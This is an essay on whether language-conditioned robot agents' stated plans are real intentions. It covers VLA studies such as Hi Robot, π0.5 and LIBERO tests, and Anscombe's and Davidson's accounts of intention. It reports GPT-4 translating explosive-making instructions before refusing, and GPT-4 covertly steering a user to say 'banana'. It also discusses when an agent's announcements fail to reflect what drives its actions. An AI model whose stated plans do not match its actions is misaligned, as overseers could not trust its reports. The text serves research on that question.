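A fixed list of skills can't cover a request such as "make me a vegetarian sandwich, I'm allergic to pickles", followed halfway through by "that's all, no more". In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), the planner is a vision-language model that writes its own short commands, such as "pick up one slice of bread", based on the request and the robot's camera images. A VLA that started from the same pretrained model turns each command into movement. The planner writes a new command every second, or as soon as the user says something.

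Almost all the language in the training data was added after the behaviour it describes. People first steered the robot through whole tasks, with only a rough label such as "make a sandwich". Shi and colleagues then cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds and labelled each one. A program used the recorded motor actions to add labels for small movements, such as "move the right arm to the left".

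These labels are enough to train the VLA, but the planner also needs examples of requests. Shi and colleagues gave a large vision-language model the camera images and the label of the next skill, and asked for something a user might have said that would lead to it. For "pick up the lettuce", the model might invent "Can you add some lettuce for me?" This applies hindsight relabelling one level up, since the request is written to fit a label that was itself written to fit the movement.

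A planner trained without the invented requests issued commands that fitted what was on the table but didn't follow the user's request, and it included forbidden ingredients. When trained with them, the planner gave commands that matched the request and the scene more often than GPT-4o's did, by over 40% on average across three kinds of task. A human evaluator who didn't know which system was running judged the commands in 20 trials per task for each system. GPT-4o was a much larger model but had no training on the robot's data, and it once told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle". When a human expert wrote the commands instead, the VLA carried them out almost without error, so most of the remaining failures came from the planner's choice of command.

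Hi Robot can also talk to the user, for instance to confirm a request. The planner writes the spoken reply together with the command. A program plays the reply aloud and removes it before passing the command to the VLA, so the words the user hears have no direct effect on the movement. The reply matches the movement only to the extent that the planner has learned to write replies and commands that fit together, and the large model generated the replies in the training data too.

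Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, also from Physical Intelligence, use a single model for both steps. Given the command "put away the dishes", the model first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then produces movements for that subtask. With ℓ for the command, ℓ̂ for the subtask, o for the observation and a for a short sequence of actions, they write

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

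The command ℓ doesn't appear in the factor that produces the actions, so it can influence the movement only through the subtask. The movement also depends on the camera images, so the subtask may not determine it. If the only object within reach is a plate, for example, the robot might pick it up whatever the subtask is. An experiment is needed to find out whether changing the subtask changes the movement.

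Most of the subtasks in π0.5's training data are descriptions that people added by hand to recordings from several kinds of robot. The rest come from live sessions in which experts guided a trained robot through a household task, one short instruction at a time. In those sessions, the expert chose each sentence to bring about the movement that followed, and the planner learns to make the same choices. The model thus learns one kind of output from both descriptions and commands, with nothing to mark which is which.

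Black and colleagues tested the robot in three homes that were not in its training data. It chose its own subtasks as it put dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, often over several minutes. In mock homes, it did clearly better than the company's earlier model, π0. That comparison can't show how much the sentences contributed, because the new model also trained on images and text from the web.

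Unlike SayCan, neither system separately estimates whether the robot can carry out a sentence. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the planner learns about the VLA's abilities only from the training examples. The labels partly make up for this because each one describes what the robot went on to do from the view paired with it, so a planner that imitates them should seldom ask for a sponge that isn't there. But a person was controlling the robot, and the VLA may fail where the person succeeded. In the live sessions, the expert chose instructions that the learned policy itself had to carry out, which helps with this problem.

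Both systems learn to announce a step mainly from sentences produced after the step was over, like the planner trained on first-person notes in the 2026 work on explicit language memory.

### Learning to produce a thought and an action

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) proposed training agents to imitate both what people do and what they say while doing it. Millions of hours of online video show people talking through a game or a repair. An agent could learn from these recordings to produce a thought first and then act on it.

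Each recording in their scheme consists of a mission m and, for every step t, an observation o_t, a thought th_t and an action a_t. One network generates thoughts and another generates actions, and training minimises

Σ_t [ −α · log π_u(th_t | m, o_1…o_t, th_1…th_{t−1}) − log π_l(a_t | m, o_1…o_t, th_t) ].

The first term penalises the upper network, π_u, for giving the recorded thought a low probability. The second does the same for the lower network, π_l, and the recorded action. The weight α, which Hu and Clune set to 2, controls how much the thought term counts relative to the action term. The lower network's actions depend directly on the mission m, unlike the actions in π0.5, so the network could learn to follow the mission and make little use of the thought.

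Hu and Clune's experiments used thoughts generated from a program instead of human thoughts. The experiments took place in BabyAI, a grid world of nine rooms in which an agent has to find objects, unlock doors and put things next to each other. BabyAI comes with a program that can solve any mission by keeping a list of subgoals. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the program's internal state into English thoughts, such as "open red door to explore", and generated a million recordings. They also added occasional stretches of random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in real video.

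The solver took each action because of the subgoal stated in the accompanying thought, so these thoughts are not hindsight descriptions. Apart from the added noise, the training data correctly state why each action happened. People who talk over a video may explain actions less reliably, and a describer who sees only the recording has to guess the reason.

Hu and Clune measured how often the agent completed missions in 512 new environments, over five training runs. The agent that imitated thoughts learned much faster than one that imitated only actions, and it was still ahead at the end of training. It also beat an agent with the same networks but no training signal for the thoughts, so the advantage did not come from network size alone. They report that the lead grew on tasks less like the training data, and that halting the agent when it announced an unsafe action prevented nearly all unsafe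 behaviour. The halting result is encouraging, but the agent's training thoughts matched the solver's plans by construction.

A detail of the training could weaken the link between thought and action. The lower network at first receives the recorded thought, which Hu and Clune gradually replace with the thought that the upper network generates. Suppose the recording contains "go to the red key" and a step to the left, but the upper network generates "go to the blue key". The lower network is still trained to step left. As with the misplaced thoughts in relabelled records, it can learn from such cases to act correctly despite the thought. The problem should shrink as the generated thoughts improve.

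#### A statement and a movement in one string of text

Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) wanted robots to announce their next move to the people around them. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, they trained one vision-language model to write a statement such as "move the yellow heart left to the green circle", followed by special symbols that stand for the movement of a robot arm across a table. The data contain 23,019 recordings of an arm pushing coloured blocks, with 399,846 captions for short stretches of the recordings. The captions were added to an existing dataset, so people probably wrote them after the recordings were made, though Wulff and colleagues do not say so.

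They compared the model's output with recordings kept out of training, but never ran the model on a robot. They used word overlap to score the statements and cosine similarity to score the movements. Cosine similarity is 1 if the predicted and recorded movements point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The model divides each dimension of a movement into a fixed number of bins, which limits how precise its predictions can be.

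| Training | Movement only | Statement and movement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bins | 0.006 | 0.145 |
| 25 bins | −0.011 | 0.097 |
| 50 bins | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 50 bins, after training on questions about robot tasks | 0.011 | 0.160 |

Producing a statement as well as a movement seems to improve the movements in three of the four cases, but they are poor throughout. Random directions would average about 0, so the models that produced only movements did no better than guessing. The best figure, 0.160, corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees. One likely cause is that the training loss treats every wrong symbol alike, so it penalises a movement that is almost right as much as one in the opposite direction.

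It is also unclear whether the statement guides the movement. With 50 bins and no extra training, the model did slightly better when it produced the movement first (0.038 against 0.011). A statement that comes afterwards can't have influenced the movement, so any real improvement must have another cause. Perhaps learning to write captions improves how the model processes images. Wulff and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees that the description fits the movement. Their scores could not reveal a mismatch, because they compare the statement with the recorded caption and the movement with the recorded movement, but not the statement with the movement.

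#### Inner speech from a describer

Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, start from a theory of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in which silent speech comes between what people perceive and what they do. Two people in the same situation may act differently because they say different things to themselves. In symbols, with m for the inner speech,

p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | s, m) · p(m | s) dm.

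Including m lets an imitator first sample an m and then act consistently with it, instead of having to treat the differences between people as noise.

Recordings of behaviour don't contain anyone's inner speech, so the system, MIMIC, uses a vision-language model, normally GPT-4o, to write it. MIMIC gives the model eight recordings at a time and prompts it to take the role of the agent and write the thoughts that distinguish each recording from the others. The results are in the first person and can sound like plans, such as gripping a box from the right to turn it, but they describe finished behaviour that the model had no part in.

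CLIP turns each description into a list of numbers. A second network learns to produce that list from the most recent few frames of the recording, and a policy learns to act on the current observation and the list. The target is the same throughout a recording, so even halfway through, the second network is learning to predict how the describer will sum up the entire attempt. While the agent runs, it generates a new list at fixed intervals but never turns it back into words, so nobody can read this inner speech.

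Trivedi and colleagues measured a robot arm's success at aligning a box and the entropy of its solutions, a measure of their variety.

| Policy | Success | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without inner speech | 66.5% | 0.47 |
| MIMIC, settings with the highest success | 80.2% | 0.42 |
| MIMIC, settings with the highest entropy | 72.3% | 0.61 |

In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game for two players, MIMIC played with a model of a human partner. The pair's average score rose from 115.8 to 151.8 in one kitchen and from 215.8 to 227.6 in another. On the box task, a policy that received random numbers in place of inner speech also beat plain imitation, though it did worse than MIMIC, so language does not explain all of the benefit. Some of it may come from giving the policy an extra input that lets it commit to one way of doing the task.

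A designer can steer the robot by writing a sentence that replaces its initial inner speech. To test this, Trivedi and colleagues used descriptions of recorded attempts as the sentences and asked GPT-4o to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the new behaviour matched. For descriptions of recordings outside the training set, average ratings were between 3.8 and 4.4. These scores are high, but GPT-4o had itself written descriptions of this kind, and the main comparison has no ratings for behaviour paired with the wrong description. If most ways of aligning a box earn a 4 for most descriptions, the sentence may have had little influence. In two of the three settings, the agent also replaced the designer's sentence with its own inner speech after 10 or 49 steps, and that speech guided the rest of the attempt.

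## What separates a stated intention from a true description?

If a planner that learned from descriptions of finished walks produces "I'm going to the red flag", and the agent then goes there, the sentence could still be a forecast rather than a stated intention, because a good forecast also comes before the event and turns out to be true. Someone can correctly announce both "I'm going to sneeze" and "I'm going to open the window", but only the second states an intention.

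In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguishes sentences about the future by how the speaker would justify them. Someone who says "I'm going to sneeze" can point to evidence, such as a tickle in the nose, while someone who says "I'm going to open the window" gives a reason for acting, perhaps that the room is stuffy. For Anscombe, a sentence expresses an intention if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason for acting.

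### One act, many descriptions

The same question also sorts descriptions of an ongoing act. Anscombe imagines a man who moves his arm up and down to pump water, pumps water to refill a house's supply, and refills the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives a further description of the same act. But if the pump squeaks and someone asks why he is making that noise, he may reply that he didn't know he was making it. He is then not making the noise intentionally, although "he is making the pump squeak" is as true as "he is pumping water".

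Knowing about an effect doesn't make it intentional either. The man may know that the water is poisoned and say that he didn't care and was only doing his job. Anscombe does not count this as a reason for poisoning anyone. She also asks whether people can settle what they intend just by what they say. The answer should be no, because otherwise a poisoner could clear himself just by saying the right thing.

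The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) illustrates the point with Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father. A relabeller could write either "he struck a man" or "he struck his father", because both are true. If the agent was trying to follow its command but failed, relabelling can't recover that aim, because the command is already known to be a false description of what the agent did.

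Anscombe remarked that people who describe what someone is doing will usually list that person's intentional actions, as *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* points out. Annotators who watched recordings of a human-operated robot therefore probably wrote sentences that the operator would have accepted. Hi Robot and π0.5 learned largely from such labels, so their training data are closer to statements of intention than labels on an agent's failures are. In a passage that Holton quotes in his lecture notes, Anscombe also held that an enquiry into intention should look first at what a person physically does. It is therefore reasonable to start from descriptions of behaviour, provided that somebody picks the ones that match what the agent intended.

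### The shopper and the detective

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man walks round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record could contain the same words, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If "butter" is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change the word. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit". It makes no difference whether the man or his wife wrote the list, so an intention and an order are alike in this respect.

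If a robot is sent for butter and returns with margarine, hindsight relabelling replaces "butter" with "margarine" in the instruction. It always changes the words to match the behaviour, as a detective would when correcting a record of what a shopper bought. The learner is then trained on the corrected record as if it were the shopping list.

| Situation | What stays fixed | What changes if words and acts disagree |
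|---|---|---|
| A shopper uses a list | The list | The basket |
| A detective keeps a record | The basket | The record |
| A relabeller describes a failed attempt | The trajectory | The instruction |
| A follower trains on the new pair | The trajectory and the new instruction | The follower's future actions |
| A planner trains on the new pair | The trajectory and the new sentence | The planner's future sentences |

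This history is arguably harmless. The man's wife could find the detective's record of last week's shopping, hand it to her husband and ask for the same again. The record would now be a shopping list, and if he came back with the wrong things, the mistake would be his. How a sentence works depends on how people use it now, not on who wrote it or why. A follower can't alter its instruction, so it can remove a mismatch only by changing its behaviour. The experiments support this argument for followers, since Jiang and colleagues' agent learned to carry out new instructions by training on descriptions of finished pushes.

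The argument is much weaker for a planner, which writes the sentence itself and so can remove a mismatch by changing it. Suppose the planner writes "pick up the butter", but the gripper slips and drifts towards the margarine next to it. A second later, the planner writes a new sentence based on the current camera image. It learned from recordings in which people moved the gripper towards whatever they wanted, so the gripper's position was evidence of their intention. If people who had the gripper in this position went on to take the margarine nine times out of ten, a planner that reproduces its data will write "pick up the margarine" just as often, even though the gripper is now there only because it slipped.

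The robot then picks up the margarine, as announced. Its latest sentence matches its movement, although it abandoned the butter for no reason. The user's command gives some protection against such switches because the planner also takes it as input, but a command such as "get me something for my toast" fits both tubs.

Relabelled data do little to teach the planner to behave like a shopper, because the describer chooses each sentence to fit its trajectory. A recording might show a robot taking the margarine, putting it back and taking the butter instead. If the describer labels the whole recording "fetch the butter", a follower can learn from the correction. If the describer labels each movement separately, the planner learns three announcements, starting with "pick up the margarine".

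Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, discusses this contrast in people's knowledge of their own actions. The detective has to observe the shopper to know what he is doing, whereas a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she will write before she starts. Her knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", a phrase Anscombe takes from Aquinas. A planner that sees the gripper drifting and predicts "pick up the margarine" knows by observation, as the detective does, only slightly earlier. The origin of the sentences therefore matters a good deal for an agent that writes them, though little for one that receives them.

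### Reasons as causes

On Newstead's reading of Anscombe, the agent's reasons supply the descriptions under which an action is intentional, and so help to determine which action it is. Anscombe did not mean that an intention produces an action the way a push produces a fall. Donald Davidson took the opposite view, that reasons cause actions, in his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Many philosophers then believed that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with making the causal view dominant again.

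For Davidson, a reason consists of something the agent wants and a belief that the action will help bring it about. A man flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will provide it. He also alerts a burglar, but not intentionally, because he does not know that anyone is there.

A want and a belief can fit an action without explaining it. Someone may want exercise and know that walking to the shop provides it, yet go only because the milk has run out. "I wanted exercise" would be a sensible reason for the walk, but not this person's reason. Davidson concludes that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. According to the notes *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, his main argument is that there is no real alternative.

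An agent's sentence can also fit its action without explaining it. The command "Go to the red flag" might lead one part of a system to write "I'm going to the red flag" and another part to walk there, without the sentence having any effect on the walk. The two would always agree because they have a common cause. Thought Cloning could work in this way, because its action network also reads the mission. To find out, an experimenter can keep the observation o and the command g fixed, replace the agent's sentence m with a different sentence m′, and check whether

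π(a | o, g, m) ≠ π(a | o, g, m′).

If the probabilities of the actions stay the same whatever the replacement, the sentence had no influence on what the agent did next.

Davidson showed ten years later that even a causal effect is not enough. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out exactly how a reason must cause an action for the action to be intentional.

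Agents trained on descriptions could have the same problem. Suppose the red flag usually stood on the left in the training walks, and the agent learned to turn left after any sentence containing "red". It writes "I'm going to the red flag", turns left and arrives. Replacing "red" with "blue" would change what the agent does, so it passes the test above. But the sentence only triggers a left turn, and the agent doesn't use its meaning. Moving the red flag to the right would reveal this, because the agent would still turn left.

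### A formal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that can separate the intended effects of an attempt from the unintended ones. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

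The formal version uses a causal model, a diagram with separate places for the agent's decision, chance events and utility, which measures how good the result is for the agent. The agent intentionally causes a set of outcomes Y in a set of circumstances W if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π′[ΣU with Y fixed as under π, in W].

The left side is the expected utility of π, the policy the agent follows. The right side is the expected utility of π′ if the outcomes in Y are guaranteed, in the circumstances W, to be what π would have made them. Y and W must also be minimal, meaning that removing anything from either would make the inequality fail. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to such a Y.

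Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurance money is worth 100 to Bob and starting the fire lowers his utility by 10, so his policy of starting the fire has a utility of 90. The alternative is to leave the garage alone.

| Guaranteed without a fire | Bob's utility without a fire | At least 90? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The car's destruction | 0 | No |
| The insurance money | 100 | Yes |
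| Both | 100 | Yes, but the car is unnecessary |

The last row shows why the set has to be minimal. Otherwise, the car's destruction would count as intended because it appears in the same set as the money.

#### Applying the definition to a relabelled walk

An agent is given the command "Go to the blue flag" and earns 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. It reaches the blue flag on eight walks out of ten and strays to the red one on the other two, so its expected utility is 0.8. If it stood still instead, it would earn nothing. If someone guaranteed that the idle agent would end up at the red flag on the two bad walks, it would still earn nothing, so reaching the red flag was a side effect. If someone guaranteed that it would end up at the blue flag on the other eight, its expected utility would be 0.8, the same as for walking, so the agent intended to reach the blue flag on those eight walks.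 A relabeller would change the instruction for the two bad walks to "Go to the red flag", which describes a side effect.

Successful walks have side effects too. If a yellow flag stands beside the path, a describer can truthfully write "Go past the yellow flag". But an idle agent would gain nothing if passing the flag were guaranteed, so passing it was not intended. Now suppose a gate blocks the path and opens only after the agent has touched the flag. An agent that walked straight to the gate would normally fail, but if the touch were guaranteed, it would do as well as one that went to the flag first. Touching the flag is therefore an intended step. The describer may write "touch the yellow flag" with or without the gate, but the sentence names an intended step only when the gate is there.

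The definition seems too strict when the agent touches the yellow flag, passes through the gate and then strays to the red flag by chance. The touch earned no reward in those circumstances, so the minimality condition excludes them from W, and the touch no longer counts as intended even though the agent touched the flag to open the gate.

Ward and colleagues define intention using the agent's own beliefs about causes and effects, which helps with a case that resembles Davidson's climber. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not know this, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running the pedestrian over. The climber is harder to classify because he knows what loosening his grip would do. The definition classifies him correctly only if whoever draws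 the causal diagram has already determined that the loosening was not a decision.

The definition is also narrower than the everyday idea of intention. It covers only the intention with which an agent acts, not intentions for the future or whether an act is intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main task of the philosophy of intention is to explain what unites these three forms. "I'm going to the red flag" is about the future, so we can use the definition to test whether the agent acted for the announced purpose, but not to establish that it had a plan when it produced the sentence.

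### One trajectory can fit several goals

An observer usually doesn't know an agent's utility or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition based on behaviour. An agent behaviourally intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome leads the agent to change its policy, again subject to minimality. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally however the environment changes, and switches policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. Few real agents meet these conditions exactly, but the test can still be informative.

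Ward and colleagues apply it to agents that other researchers had trained in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right, avoiding obstacles, to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent trained on this version reaches the coin, so a describer could truthfully write "get the coin" or "go to the right-hand end". When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. An agent trained with coins in many different places did go for the coin. The two agents can produce the same trajectories in the standard version, so telling them apart requires moving the coin rather than recording more standard runs.

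Failures can be just as ambiguous. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square in a grid. The model could see the entire grid, yet it chose worse moves when the grid was larger or contained more obstacles. The researchers then trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. These networks correctly identified the contents of 69% to 75% of the squares, depending on the grid's size.

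Many moves that were poor on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. An agent that seems to wander off may be heading straight for where its internal map places the goal. A describer who sees only the movement might write "go to the corner", which is true of the walk but misses the agent's aim. However, the reconstructions were blurred. Arghal and colleagues could explain still more of the moves when they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes a chance match more likely.

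They also tested whether the model would pick up a key. When a locked door blocked the route, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model was still drawn to it. "Pick up the key" would be an accurate label in both grids. In the grid with a door, the label would also seem to name a step towards the goal. The other grid casts doubt on this, because an agent that pursued the key only to unlock the door should have ignored it when there was no door.

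Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, point out that observed behaviour can often be explained by several reward functions, and they study how language can help. Their example is a teacher who helps a learner pick mushrooms. An instruction names the mushroom to pick, so it supplies part of a policy. A description gives information about rewards, for instance that being blue lowers a mushroom's value by 2. If the learner will make H choices, the value of a sentence is

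(1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future,

where U_present is the expected reward from the current choice and U_future is the average expected reward from later ones. When the learner made only one choice, instructions earned 1.75, the highest possible average. As the number of choices grew, descriptions of rewards did better because they also applied to mushrooms that the learner had yet to see.

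Hindsight descriptions lack this advantage because "the agent touched the yellow flag" contains nothing about what the agent, or anyone else, values. Relabelling turns the sentence into an instruction, so a follower can learn to touch the yellow flag when told to, but not what touching it was for. A stated purpose also helps people who rely on an agent's announcements predict what it will do. If it announces "I'm going to touch the yellow flag to open the gate", they can expect it to skip the flag if the gate is already open, which they couldn't tell from "I'm going to touch the yellow flag" alone.

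### Four tests for a stated intention

These arguments suggest four ways to check whether an agent's sentence states an intention or only predicts the agent's behaviour.

| Test | Result for a stated intention | Result for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Check when the sentence appears | Before the act | Also before the act |
| Replace the sentence but keep the command and the scene | The act changes to match the new sentence | The act stays the same |
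| Push the agent off course | The agent returns to what it announced | The agent continues on the new course, and its next sentence changes |
| Guarantee an effect in advance | The agent stops working towards it if the sentence named it as the aim, and carries on if it was a side effect | The sentence may name an effect that makes no difference to the agent |

The order of statement and act can't distinguish an intention from a forecast, but it does rule out explanations that the agent produces after acting. One version of Wulff and colleagues' model fails this test because it produces the movement before the statement.

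Replacing the agent's stated intention with a different sentence shows whether the sentence influences what the agent does, and pushing the agent off course helps to show whether the sentence's meaning guides the action. An agent may sensibly change its plan when circumstances change. If the red flag falls over, for example, it may announce that it will go to the blue one instead. A new sentence counts against the agent when nothing has changed except that the agent itself has drifted off course.

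Relabelled data are most likely to cause trouble when behaviour has side effects. Suppose 40 of 100 walks to the blue flag also pass the yellow one, and the describer names one of the two flags at random for those 40, so that about 20 of the 100 labels name the yellow flag. A planner that reproduces these labels will announce "I'm going to the yellow flag" before about one in five of these walks, even though the agent is heading for the blue flag. The agent would pass the yellow flag on many of those walks, so the announcement would often be true.

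Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and guaranteed that outcome in some of the conversations. The model dropped hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana straight away, but went on hinting when the user mentioned an apple. One would expect this pattern if the model intended the user to say "banana".

Another conversation shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". By this test, the refusal suggests that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. But the added sentence also named the explosive in English, so GPT-4 may only then have recognised what it was translating, or it may have given more weight to avoiding harm. A verbal guarantee can change more than the outcome it is meant to fix, so the test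 is easier to interpret when an experimenter can fix the outcome physically, by opening a gate or moving a coin.

A thermostat might seem to pass all four tests. The number on its dial is set before the room warms up, and changing the number changes the heating. If someone opens a window, the thermostat brings the temperature back. It switches off if the room is already warm, but not because someone has already paid the gas bill. The dial works like a shopping list, but one written by a person. Similarly, a follower that obeys a person's command acts on a sentence it didn't produce. For a sentence to be the agent's own stated intention, the agent has to produce it as well as act on it. By Anscombe's standard, the agent would also need a reason to give when asked why.

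## Does changing the sentence change the behaviour?

The simplest way to find out whether a robot uses an instruction is to change the instruction and keep the scene the same. Researchers have done this with many vision-language-action models, and the robots often carry on with whatever task they learned in that scene. Much of this is due to the training data, because a policy that learns by imitation comes to depend on words only if they help it predict the recorded actions.

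### What the words add to the picture

Suppose every training recording that starts with a closed drawer in view has the instruction "open the drawer". A policy that uses only the picture can then predict the recorded movements as well as one that also uses the instruction.

Information theory makes this precise. The entropy H(g | o) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone who has seen the scene o still is about the instruction g. The conditional mutual information I(a; g | o) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once the person also sees the action a:

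I(a; g | o) = H(g | o) − H(g | o, a) ≤ H(g | o).

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty, H(g | o, a), can't be negative. *LangForce* (2026) uses this bound to explain why VLAs neglect language.

| Instructions that occur with one scene | Upper limit, H(g \| o) |
|---|---|
| One | 0 bits |
| Two, one of them 90% of the time | 0.47 bits |
| Two, equally often | 1 bit |
| Ten, equally often | 3.3 bits |

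Mutual information is symmetric, so I(a; g | o) also measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) both derive that if H(g | o) is at most ε, the best policy that ignores language has an imitation loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses it. Both also argue that training tends to find the policy that ignores language because it is simpler. When the bound is zero, a policy can ignore the words without increasing its loss, although it doesn't have to.

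A high bound is no guarantee either. If annotators describe the opening of the drawer with ten equally common paraphrases, H(g | o) is 3.3 bits, but the movement reveals nothing about which paraphrase they chose, so the mutual information is still zero. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, therefore derive a lower limit. They write c for a short command, such as "turn left", that a program can read off the movement:

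I(a; g | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | g, o).

The first term is large when many different movements follow the same view, and the second is zero when the full instruction determines the movement. The lower limit is 0 if ten instructions are paraphrases for one movement, and 3.3 bits, the same as the upper limit, if each of the ten has its own movement.

This explains why recordings of play suit hindsight labels so well. A robot at play in front of one table might open the drawer, press a button, move a block or lift a cup. If these are equally common, the labels bring the bound to 2 bits. If all the recordings show the drawer opening, the bound stays at zero even when every label is correct, because labels can't add variety to the behaviour. Failures help because they do add variety. If a robot is always given the command "open the drawer" but pushes the block instead one time in ten, its recordings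 supply 0.47 bits after relabelling and none before.

The bound also shrinks during an attempt, because the picture reveals the task once the gripper is moving towards the drawer. If ten tasks are possible but the picture reveals the task after the first tenth of the attempt, the bound averages only 0.33 bits over all steps. So even a policy trained on varied play gains little from the words after the first moments.

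### Removing or changing the instruction

Most tests of language use are based on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Its ten-task suites differ in how much the robot needs the instruction to identify the task. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) worked out from the task files that the Object suite has a different scene for each of its ten tasks, while the Goal suite has ten tasks in a single scene. The bound is therefore about zero for Object and 3.3 bits for Goal, at least at the start of an attempt.

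Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran three VLAs on these suites with and without the instruction.

| Model | Object suite: with instruction | Object suite: without | Goal suite: with instruction | Goal suite: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 56.6% | 98.0% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 98.8% | 26.8% | 95.8% | 3.4% |

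A robot that always did the same one of the ten Goal tasks would succeed 10% of the time, so OpenVLA-OFT behaves almost exactly as the bound suggests. π0 does not, because it lost most of its success on the Object suite even though the scene alone identified the task. It may have learned to rely on words it didn't need, or the blank instruction may have disrupted it because it had never been trained on one.

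A few months earlier, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had criticised LIBERO in *LIBERO-PRO* for testing robots on their training tasks, with changes in starting position too small to notice. Their version changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the background. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 attempts per task. All three scored above 90% on the original tasks, but their scores nearly collapsed when the positions or the tasks changed. The best result they single out is π0.5's 38% on the Goal suite with changed positions, where the other two scored 0.

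They also described individual failures. When the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket was replaced with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements and still fetched the salad dressing. When the bottle was removed, the robot closed its gripper on the empty spot, and when a can of alphabet soup was put there instead, it took the soup.

A test of whether a policy uses language should keep the scene the same and change the task in the instruction. Moving an object changes the scene but not the sentence, and a policy that ignores words will pass any test that only rephrases the instruction. Xu and colleagues used altered tasks, with the scene unchanged, to train robots with hindsight labels. These tasks have a weakness as a test if success is the only measure, because a robot may understand the new instruction but fail to carry it out.

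Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by recording which object the gripper touched. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 new instructions that a robot could carry out in familiar scenes.

| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the scene's old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

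The last column is the most informative because it shows competent behaviour in response to the wrong instruction. Lack of skill explains only part of the failure. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scenes in one suite, the models' average success at the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%.

### When a word stands for a place

A robot can also respond to a change of instruction without using what the words mean. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, gave six VLAs new requests in familiar scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location of the old task. When the request changed, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood during training, even though a different object was now there.

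These robots pass the test of replacing the sentence, but they resemble the imagined agent that turned left whenever it read "red". The bound explains this too, with the roles of word and picture swapped. If the butter was in the same place in every training recording, then once the policy is given the word "butter", the picture of where the butter is adds no information about where to reach.

π0.5 is an odd case because part of the model does locate the object. Attention is the mechanism by which one part of such a network draws on another. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the attention that the bottle's name gave to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Even so, with objects moved in this way, the arm reached the right one in only 42 of 200 attempts.

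Attention that follows the bottle is only a correlation, so Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside the model to test what those connections did. The instruction can affect movement either by changing how the model processes the image, which then guides the arm, or by feeding directly into the part that generates movement. The counts below exclude reaches to places used in another training task, so the first figure is 29 rather than 42.

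| Version of π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 |
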